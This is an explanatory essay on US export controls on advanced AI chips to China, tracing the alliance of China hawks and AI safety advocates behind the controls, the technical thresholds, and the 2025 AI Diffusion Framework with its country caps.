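# US chip export controls as an alliance of China hawks and AI safety advocates, compared with the alliance for securing model weights

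## What the controls are, and the two reasons for supporting them

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time its policy has been to refuse the licence. Similar rules cover the machines that make such chips. These rules are export controls, which are legal limits on which goods may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them.

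Two groups with different aims support the controls. China hawks are politicians, officials and analysts whose first priority for American policy is limiting China's power, though they disagree about how to do it. AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose first concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse or because its makers lose control of it. Together they form the chip coalition. Much the same mix of people also wants AI companies to guard their best models against theft, forming a second alliance, the weight-security coalition.

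### Chips, training and weights

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the user's words into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to produce a reply. Training sets the weights by having the computer repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text, check the prediction against the real word and adjust the weights slightly. Nearly all of this work consists of simple multiplications and additions, and an AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of them at once.

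The H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a critique of the chip controls, recounts. A single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Finishing in ninety days would take about 13,000 H100s at their theoretical peak, and probably two or three times as many in practice, because chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Developers also need chips for the experiments that come before the final run.

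Very few companies can make such a chip. Nvidia designs most of them but relies on TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. All three companies are based in the United States or places friendly to it, which is why the US government can hope to keep the chips out of China.

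Model weights are much harder to contain than chips. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Frontier models are larger, but they are still files, and anyone who copies one has the model without paying for the training and needs only enough chips to run it. The owner still has the original and may not notice the copying.

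### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, so a new control can take effect almost at once, and a later administration can undo it just as fast.

A seller has to work out how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to and who the buyer is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the October 2023 version of the rules to several examples. An application to send an H100 to China would probably fail. So would one for a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, because BIS looks at where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. A Saudi subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud would probably get the same chip. For a German subsidiary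 of Tencent, another Chinese firm, BIS would decide case by case. The applicant must attach a purchase order and state the shipment's total computing power, and BIS generally licenses no more chips than the order lists.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutes that it regards as a threat. Sellers need a licence to supply them, often even with goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one.

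The controls are powerful because they reach goods that never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies American law to chips made abroad with American equipment or software. TSMC uses both, so it needs permission from Washington to ship an advanced chip from Taiwan to China. The rule is hard to apply because a factory cannot easily tell from a customer's design file how powerful the finished chip will be. In 2023 BIS told manufacturers to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip). In January 2025 it told them to presume that an advanced processor falls under the controls unless, for example, an approved designer vouches for its performance.

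CSET noted early on that the controls still let Chinese companies rent the chips from cloud providers based in other countries, a practice known as offshore rental.

BIS can also loosen a control by changing how it judges license applications, while leaving the technical limits in place. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, moving exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of the same chips to China from third countries still face the presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). For a few months in 2025, US export rules also included a new BIS control category for the weights of certain advanced models whose owners keep the weights private.

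### Rating a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition stands in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second. The formula doubles it because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the datasheet. The seller does the calculation for every number format the chip supports and uses the highest result.

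Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a trick in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Performance is half as high without it, according to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet (2024). The controls use the figure without sparsity, which is 989.5, and multiplying that by 16 gives 15,832. The 8-bit figure is 3,958, and half of that times 8 is also 15,832.

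The performance of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia built for the Chinese market, is harder to check because Nvidia does not seem to have published a datasheet. A would-be buyer who asked for one on Nvidia's forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, was told to contact the sales team. Analysts usually put the chip at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. That fits *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, which gives the H200 more than six times the H20's processing power. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100.

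BIS requires a full licence for a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100 exceeds that limit more than threefold. Supporters of the controls, such as IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank), often describe it as almost ten times over, but they are using a lower limit of 1,600. That limit applies only to chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to CSET, BIS added it in 2023, probably because it worried that Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. Lighter rules begin at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2. Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to avoid even these, with a TPP of 2,368 and, on a die of 814 square millimetres, a density of about 2.9.

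TPP measures how fast a chip does arithmetic but leaves out memory performance. When a finished model answers questions, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at running models in this way. So a chip with a low TPP can still be very useful for running models, which now plays a large part in improving them.

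### The competition rationale

The competition rationale for a control is that it keeps the United States ahead of China. The government's version of this rationale is military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present controls, BIS cited the "vast resources" that China had mobilised to modernise its defences. It later listed the uses of frontier models that worried it, including unmanned combat systems, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks.

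Hawks in Congress describe the rivalry more broadly. When House Speaker Kevin McCarthy launched a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023, he accused Xi Jinping of seeking the "pilfering of the American economy" (Kuntz 2024, *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*). Kuntz observes that American policymakers seem to worry more about losing to China than about almost any other risk from AI, and that they rarely explain in detail what they fear an AI-equipped China would do.

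Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more specific argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argues that more computing power reliably yields better models, so companies spend more on each generation even as the cost of any given ability falls. Building AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips, he expects, and will probably happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies will have those chips. If China also gets millions of chips, the world will be "bipolar", and China could take the lead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If it doesn't, the world will be "unipolar" for a time, and the United States and its allies might make their lead last, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. He concludes that only well-enforced controls can keep China from getting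 millions of chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the policy would also suit its business. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* describes his argument as a choice between an American and a Chinese dystopia that leaves out other possibilities.

People who accept the competition rationale can still disagree about a given sale. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended controlled sales of the H200 by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). CFR argued that the chip's power was a reason to keep it out of China.

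Gupta and Reddie argue that because Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, limiting computing power became a goal in itself, and officials could then trade the limits away for industrial advantage. They also point out that much military AI needs little computing power. Ukraine's forces, for example, use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. This is a strong objection to the claim that chip limits keep AI out of Chinese weapons, but it matters less to people who worry about the frontier models themselves, which do need the chips.

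### The safety rationale

The safety rationale starts from that worry. Its supporters back a control because it lowers the risk of catastrophe from AI, whoever builds it. One argument is that with fewer developers in the race, there are fewer chances for one to be careless and fewer parties who would have to agree on precautions. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei counted three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier, and said one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had now joined them. He said that whether DeepSeek stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get.

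Another argument for the controls is that a lead would give a country time to test its systems. If two countries are level, neither can stop to test a worrying system without falling behind, but a country a year ahead could spend some of that year on testing and still be in front. The argument depends on the leader choosing to do so, which chip controls do nothing to ensure.

Chips could also help verify agreements, because an inspector could in principle confirm from them that a country was keeping to an agreed limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why researchers prefer to regulate compute, the processing power used to train and run models, rather than data or algorithms. Compute is "detectable", because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity; "excludable", because governments can deny people chips; and "quantifiable",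 because operations can be counted. The H100 already has internal counters for the operations it performs, but they were meant for debugging, and a determined government could tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates that proper metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

The last part of the safety case is leverage. If one side controls something the other badly wants, it can offer access in return for restraint. The treaty proposals that Ansari surveys include the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries that renounced nuclear weapons keep access to civilian nuclear technology. Such a bargain works only while the other side cannot make its own chips. Ansari thinks this period is getting shorter, and CSET expected in 2023 that the controls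 would push Chinese companies to find domestic replacements, so the controls may reduce the leverage that safety advocates hope to use.

### Where the two reasons lead

Some people hold both rationales. *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, from OODA Loop, notes that Amodei wrote an op-ed for stronger controls with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. When ChinaTalk's host asked how someone who had warned about racing came to favour export controls, Amodei answered that the two "aren't really opposed". He is right about selling a million top chips to China, since both rationales imply refusing the sale. On other questions they imply different answers. The table shows what each rationale implies on its own, though few people follow only one.

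| Question | Competition rationale | Safety rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries should face limits? | China, its partners and places that resell to them; allies buy freely | Any country where a new frontier developer could start, allies included |
| How much leakage is tolerable? | A fair amount, if China's total stays far below America's | Little: one training run's worth of chips can add a racer, and missing chips spoil verification |
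| Should companies sell older chips to China? | Yes, if sales keep buyers dependent on American technology and the gap stays wide; otherwise no | No, unless inspectors can track them, since many old chips can replace fewer new ones |
| What is a lead for? | Staying ahead, and building military and economic strength | Testing, security and slower development |
| When should the controls end? | When China is no longer a rival, or can make equal chips itself | When a verifiable agreement replaces them, perhaps in exchange for one |

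DeepSeek shows how much supporters of the controls can disagree about leakage. Amodei did not think the controls were ever meant to stop "a few tens of thousands of chips", which is a small loss compared with the millions he had in mind. But DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips in all, some bought legally and some probably smuggled, and with them it became the extra competitor in his own count. Someone concerned with the gap between the US and China can accept that, but for someone who wants to limit the number of developers, it is already a setback.

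## How the alliance formed, 2018 to 2024

When officials designed the controls, China hawks and AI safety advocates both believed that more computing power makes better models and that a handful of companies in friendly countries supply the chips. This shared belief, which some people had reached through a fight over telecoms equipment and others through AI research, allowed them to back the same rule before quarrels over leakage began.

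### Huawei and the AI triad

The telecoms fight began in 2018, when the first Trump administration barred American companies for a few months from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment. It then turned to Huawei, ZTE's larger rival. In 2020, officials who wanted to stop Huawei from spreading its 5G base stations around the world realised that they could cut it off from chips made by TSMC, because TSMC's factories need American technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, gave this account in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said Biden's team used the same method to deny certain chips to all of China, rather than every chip to one company. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also credited Trump's team in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of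 China*, saying it had started the technology restrictions that his own team "built" into a strategy.

Research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) helped connect AI safety advocates with China hawks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that counts catastrophic risk from AI among its main causes, gave Georgetown $55 million to open CSET in 2019. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Ben Buchanan, a CSET scholar, supplied the idea that caught on. In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, Buchanan (2020) summarised modern AI in one sentence: machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data.

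A government might therefore try to deny a rival data, algorithms or compute. Gupta and Reddie recount that Buchanan thought data "overvalued and overhyped" for this purpose. In a Foreign Affairs article that summer, he granted that China did well in both data and algorithms. But compute came from a few factories that Washington could influence, and he called it "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

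The idea would have mattered much less if AI progress had depended mainly on cleverness. In January 2020, Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic with him, published evidence that progress depended heavily on scale. They trained language models of many sizes, measured how badly each one predicted the next word, and fitted curves to the results that they called scaling laws. In the curve for computing power, the error falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the compute used in training. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Because the curve was smooth over a very wide range, a developer could predict how much more chips would improve a model. Each equal improvement also takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so a country with a fixed supply of chips falls further behind at every step.

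Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that this paper "put real math" behind an intuition that only a few people held. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released a few months later, convinced him the intuition was right.

Congress heard similar advice. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, urged the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. In September 2020, Matheny asked a House committee for joint controls with allies on the machines that make advanced chips.

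Several of these people joined the government in 2021. Matheny went to the White House science office. Buchanan also went to the White House, and he names Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, McGuire and Teddy Collins as fellow believers in the importance of compute. Khan had written CSET's papers on chip controls. Sullivan set up a new directorate for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Chhabra led it.

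McGuire says that some colleagues were completely convinced the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility. They agreed on the policy anyway, because they expected it to be worthwhile "no matter what". If compute turned out to matter enormously, the controls would be very valuable, and if it didn't, the country would have lost little. The second claim is weak, because the controls could provoke Chinese retaliation or speed up China's own chip industry whether or not the scaling laws held.

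### The rule of 7 October 2022

The public learned on 1 September 2022 that Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their best AI chips to China, five weeks before the full rule, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. In between, Sullivan changed the goal in a speech. For years the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, on what he called a sliding scale, but he now said that for advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Kevin Wolf, who had run export policy at the Commerce Department under Obama, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

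Under the rule that followed, a seller needed a licence to export a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because thousands of chips train a large model together and must keep passing partial results to one another. BIS presumably reasoned that chips with slow links would be little use in a big cluster. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

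The limits on chipmaking went further. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, summarised them three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), an event at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The rule covered tools for making:

- processors at 14 nanometres or finer;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or finer;
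- NAND, the memory that stores files, with 128 or more layers.

The rules also covered the parts that Chinese firms would need to build chipmaking tools themselves. Americans could no longer help run the most advanced production lines in China, even by calibrating a machine. BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 supercomputing firms already on the Entity List. It would presume denial of license applications for Chinese-owned factories and review those for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. Estevez stressed that China could go on making older chips for "washing machines and the like".

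The limits on chipmaking tools took effect immediately. The limits on American staff followed on 12 October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the limits on chips on 21 October.

Officials gave military reasons for the controls. BIS cited China's supercomputers and its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Estevez told the CNAS audience that the controls were "purely about national security". He named radar, missile seekers, precision weapons, autonomous vehicles and the AI that Beijing uses to suppress its own population, but he never mentioned AI escaping human control. When a Carnegie Endowment researcher suggested that the controls might harm China's economy more than its military, he replied that national security would trump that concern.

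One of Estevez's answers did suit both camps. When Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the chip threshold would rise as technology improved, Estevez said that BIS had set a floor and expected to stay on it. Under the sliding scale, China could always buy chips that had once been the best. With a fixed floor, the gap between what American and Chinese developers can buy grows each time Nvidia brings out a new product. McGuire compares the effect to "boiling the frog". He says DeepSeek's success in early 2025 did not surprise him, because the controls were always going to hurt more later.

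### The A800 and H800, and the revision of October 2023

Nvidia designed around the rule within a few weeks. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so the company could slow the links between chips without reducing the chips' computing speed. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and, from 2023, the H800.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
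|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |

Slower links between chips reduce efficiency somewhat, but good engineers can recover much of the loss by rearranging the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Sullivan conceded in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that the link-speed criterion "didn't make sense".

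By June 2023 the administration was considering a broader restriction, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023). BIS published it that October. The rule dropped the link-speed condition and added a lower threshold for dense chips. A data-centre chip needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92.

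Officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. Both chips do exceed that threshold, but they already scored above 4,800, so removing the link-speed condition was enough to capture them.

The density threshold guards against a different workaround, which is to split a chip into smaller ones. An A100 cut in half would score about 2,500, well under 4,800, and a Chinese buyer could order twice as many. But it would also have half the area, so its density would stay at 6.0 and it would still need a licence. A designer can get under the density limit only by using more silicon for the same amount of arithmetic, which raises the cost of every operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to "preempt future workarounds", and it also required sellers to notify it before shipping certain chips just below the thresholds.

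CSET pointed out that the new controls covered some powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, as well as the ones that developers need for frontier models. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, given another chance, the team would have used the density measure in 2022.

### Memory and tools, December 2024

The next major tightening targeted Chinese companies that designed their own AI chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company made nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. On 2 December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence to export this memory to China if a stack's bandwidth exceeded 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to BIS, every stack then in production exceeded that limit. It used the foreign direct product rule to cover the Korean factories. The requirement did not apply to memory already packaged with a permitted processor, so Nvidia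 could keep selling the H20 to China.

On the same day, BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List. It extended the foreign direct product rule to tools made abroad, but exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

Those two exemptions reflect Washington's choice in 2022 to negotiate rather than use the rule from the start to stop Dutch and Japanese firms selling advanced tools to China. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, told both Buchanan and Sullivan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls came in. Sullivan accepted that China got more equipment because Washington negotiated, and said that some firms had allowed stockpiling. He defended the choice because he thinks coercing allies does real long-term harm, though he admitted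 he couldn't prove it. Buchanan listed a near-total ban on tools as the more aggressive option and said he would have liked to do more, and faster, throughout.

### How broad should the controls be?

Officials did not all agree on this. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he had to weigh Chinese retaliation, the need to separate military technology from ordinary commerce, and whether allies and companies would go along. He also had to organise a government with "very different views". His approach was "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies. A friend in the technology business told him that the controls should cover more technologies, including older chips.

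Buchanan called his own view "maximalist". He remembers someone in a meeting telling him that he had worked out the theory, "but what we're doing here is practice". He accepts that Sullivan's job required balancing concerns that his own did not. Their disagreement seems to have been mild. Buchanan says that Sullivan gave the team "a lot of rope", and Sullivan recalls no "knockdown, drag-out fights" over whether to force the allies to act on tools.

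The Commerce Department is harder to place. Estevez described his approach as "protect what we must, promote where we can" and ruled out a general decoupling of the US and Chinese economies, a narrower position than Buchanan's. Yet he also said that nobody had ever asked him to balance security against trade, and he called himself the country's chief technology protection officer. His boss, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, sounded like a hawk in December 2023 when she asked for more money to enforce the controls. *We cannot let China get these chips* (Martin, 2023) takes its title from her remarks.

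A year later, weeks before she left office, Raimondo was much cooler about the controls. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told the Wall Street Journal (Ward and Fitch 2024, *Raimondo*). She called the controls "speed bumps", a remark Asia Times also reported. She said the CHIPS and Science Act, which put about $53 billion into American chipmaking and research, "matters more than export controls".

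Raimondo did not entirely disown her policy by calling the controls a speed bump, since a speed bump still slows a car. Buchanan also says that, at best, the controls buy time. They disagree about how much time to seek and how hard to work for it. Buchanan wanted the largest lead he could get, while Raimondo thought the extra effort should go into building things at home. Safety advocates have reason to worry about either view, because under both, the US would use the time to get further ahead.

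### How much safety advocates shaped the policy

In 2023 a critic argued in a left-wing American magazine that longtermists were behind the controls. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future, above all from human extinction, should be a leading moral priority, and many AI safety advocates hold it. Much of the critic's evidence is public record. Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied extinction risks, and had called human survival a neglected subject. Carrick Flynn, who had helped run a related centre on AI governance, wrote a CSET brief on export controls in February 2020. Khan moved from CSET to the National Security Council in April 2021. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, where much of this work took place.

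The critic inferred that the rule reflected these people's fears about AI, but the textual evidence is poor. The passage he cites is about China using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to watch its citizens, and any China hawk could have written it. The timing is also a problem, because Matheny had left to run RAND, a large policy research institute, by July 2022. And Schmidt's commission, which the critic treats as an early promoter of these ideas, wanted a lead of two generations, the standard that Sullivan rejected.

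Chhabra still defends Sullivan's decision with an argument from the Cold War. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says that the West never set out to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. That idea caught on after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great rival planning to fight it, and he says the country has such a rival again.

The officials have talked about their motives, though not in reply to the critic. Buchanan said the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", referring to artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. He said the team had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that everything in that justification was true. Chhabra, however, said language models were "a big focus" in 2022. He said nuclear modelling was the easiest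 thing for people to understand, but it did not use enough chips for the controls to really affect it.

Chhabra's remark partly supports the critic, since the public case for the rule left out much of what its designers had in mind. But the missing part seems to have been their expectation that language models would soon matter a great deal to national power. When McGuire was asked on the CFR podcast how officials had ranked the risks from AI, he talked about battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, cyber attacks and the economic rewards of being ahead. He did not mention loss of control. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic and Buchanan advises the company, so neither is a disinterested witness. Still, Anthropic often talks about catastrophic risk, so they have no obvious motive to hide a safety rationale.

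The documented influence of AI safety advocates is on the premise of the policy. Researchers who worried about AI did early work on scaling, a foundation with the same worry funded the centre that applied this work to chips, and several of the centre's people took the argument into government. It is unclear from their public arguments for the controls whether any of them also wanted fewer developers in the race for safety reasons. Buchanan remembers Matheny asking, once the team had identified compute as a point of leverage, how many others like it there were, a question that would come naturally to either a China hawk or someone worried about extinction.

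Most of the rule's supporters had no connection to any of this. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues for keeping advanced compute from China mainly because it could strengthen China's military or authoritarian governments. Even CSET was not unanimous. A month after the rule came out, two CSET fellows, Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang, discussed on a podcast whether the government's goal was clear, according to Schneider's *Export Controls for AI* (2022).

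Some safety advocates also wanted limits on compute worldwide, but people could support the controls on China without supporting those. An expert on AI workloads who had played a leading role in advising the federal government on the chip controls opposed worldwide limits in an online essay. He thought some export controls were justifiable, as were rules requiring sellers to check who their customers are, and he accepted that AI might escape its makers' control. But he thought severe limits on the world's compute, including Americans', would probably be more dangerous than the risk they were meant to reduce, because whoever administered the limits could use them to make authoritarian rule permanent.

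Supporters of such limits often compared chips to uranium, but he thought the comparison failed. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without monitoring people who use the electricity. Chips have thousands of uses, and inspectors can find the dangerous ones only by looking at what users are doing. He had spent months searching for a technical method that would flag only the dangerous work and keep the rest private, and had concluded that there probably wasn't one.

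Safety advocates can answer that only a few buildings are large enough for frontier training, and that inspecting those would leave ordinary users alone. That is a good answer for today's frontier models, but it weakens with time because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, according to an estimate CNAS cites. At that rate, a developer could match today's best model in three years with less than a twentieth of the chips, and inspectors trying to prevent that would have to check many more buildings.

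## The worldwide chip rule of January 2025 and its repeal

By 2024 the argument over chips had spread to countries that were neither close American allies nor rivals. In October 2023 BIS had extended its licence requirement from China to many other countries, about 40 in all according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). One was the United Arab Emirates, which had money, cheap energy and a plan to become a centre of AI. It now needed the US government's permission to buy the chips.

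### Deny the Gulf or supply it

Microsoft agreed that spring to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that runs data centres. G42 promised to stop working with Huawei and other Chinese companies, but the deal was worth little without licences for Nvidia's chips. Biden administration officials disagreed about granting them. That October, CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) described a quiet review of the Microsoft licences by the administration's national security experts, and news reports that the Commerce Department might restrict chip exports to the Emirates and other countries.

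Both sides were China hawks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo led the officials who wanted to supply foreign partners, because they expected a country that couldn't get American technology to take China's. They applied the same reasoning to network switches and even to the railways that carry copper out of African mines. The CNAS article supported Raimondo's position but acknowledged that partnerships like the one with G42 meant "rolling the dice".

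Officials who wanted to withhold the chips doubted that only friendly buyers would use them. A reseller could ship them to China, or a Chinese company could rent time on them remotely.

Much depended on whether Huawei could take the business. It had done so in telecoms, where it could make as many base stations as it could sell, but the controls on chipmaking tools limited how many AI chips China could produce. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them inside China. If he was right, a Gulf state that Washington turned away would have struggled to fill a large data centre with Chinese chips. Raimondo's side could answer that countries keep their first supplier for many years, and that Huawei's chip shortage would eventually end.

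Neither side asked whether the world should have another place able to train frontier models, which is the first question a safety advocate would ask. BIS took up that question a few months later, in its next major rule.

### A licence for every country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Framework, on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's inauguration. The rule gave companies until 15 May to comply, which left the next administration to decide whether they would have to.

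The earlier controls covered places where even a few advanced chips could help an army or an intelligence service. The new rule addressed large quantities of chips, even in countries like Brazil where a hundred would raise no concern, because tens of thousands in one building could train a frontier model that somebody might then steal or misuse. BIS therefore required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but eased the requirement depending on where the buyer was and where its parent company was headquartered.

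| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No licence for most purchases, if the buyer promises not to pass the chips on or rent outsiders enough of them to train a frontier model |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial, as before |
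| Middle group | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates | Limits on quantity, with several ways around them |

BIS chose the allies based on whether their governments had measures against diversion (the resale of legally bought chips to forbidden buyers) and whether their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

A buyer in the middle group had several ways to get chips:

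- It could place small orders without a licence, as long as the exporter gave BIS notice and all its purchases in a calendar year stayed under 26.9 million TPP.
- It could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until the country as a whole reached 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and after that it would refuse. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to double that cap.
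- It could apply to become a validated end user, a data-centre operator that BIS had vetted. Chips for these trusted operators did not count against the country's cap at all, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained.

### What the caps meant in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a cap of 790 million works out as follows:

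790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,899 chips

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, makes the same conversion and rounds the result to 50,000 high-end chips. A country that bought newer, faster chips would get fewer of them under the same cap. The cap was a total for three years, and chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it.

The other limits can be converted in the same way. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation, lists the quarterly quotas for operators that BIS trusted in only one country.

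| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One trusted operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One trusted operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS seems to have chosen the quotas as round numbers of H100s and then converted them. Every quota in the quarterly table is an exact multiple of 15,825, which is almost the H100's rating. For example, 633 million is 40,000 times 15,825, and 5,064 million is 320,000 times 15,825.

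Frontier training would still have been possible under these limits. A country that put all 50,000 chips into one cluster could in theory do 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for the most advanced models, in about 23 days. At a more realistic third to half of peak speed, the run would take seven to ten weeks. BIS said that countries within their caps could build any model "short of the frontier". That depended on the frontier advancing, which BIS expected, noting that leading developers were increasing the scale of training severalfold each year.

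BIS applied the small-order exception's limit of 1,700 H100s to each buyer, and the purchases did not count towards the country's cap. One buyer's 1,700 chips would need nearly two years at full speed to do 10^26 operations, but thirty companies that each bought the maximum would together have another 50,000 chips within a year, as could a smuggler with enough shell companies.

A commentator in the National Law Review criticized the uniform cap for giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allocation, and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS.

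### Trusted operators and their conditions

The country caps mattered less than they seemed to, because trusted operators had separate quotas. A single vetted company could eventually hold more than six times as many chips as the rest of its country combined. The rule therefore steered large clusters towards companies that had agreed to inspection.

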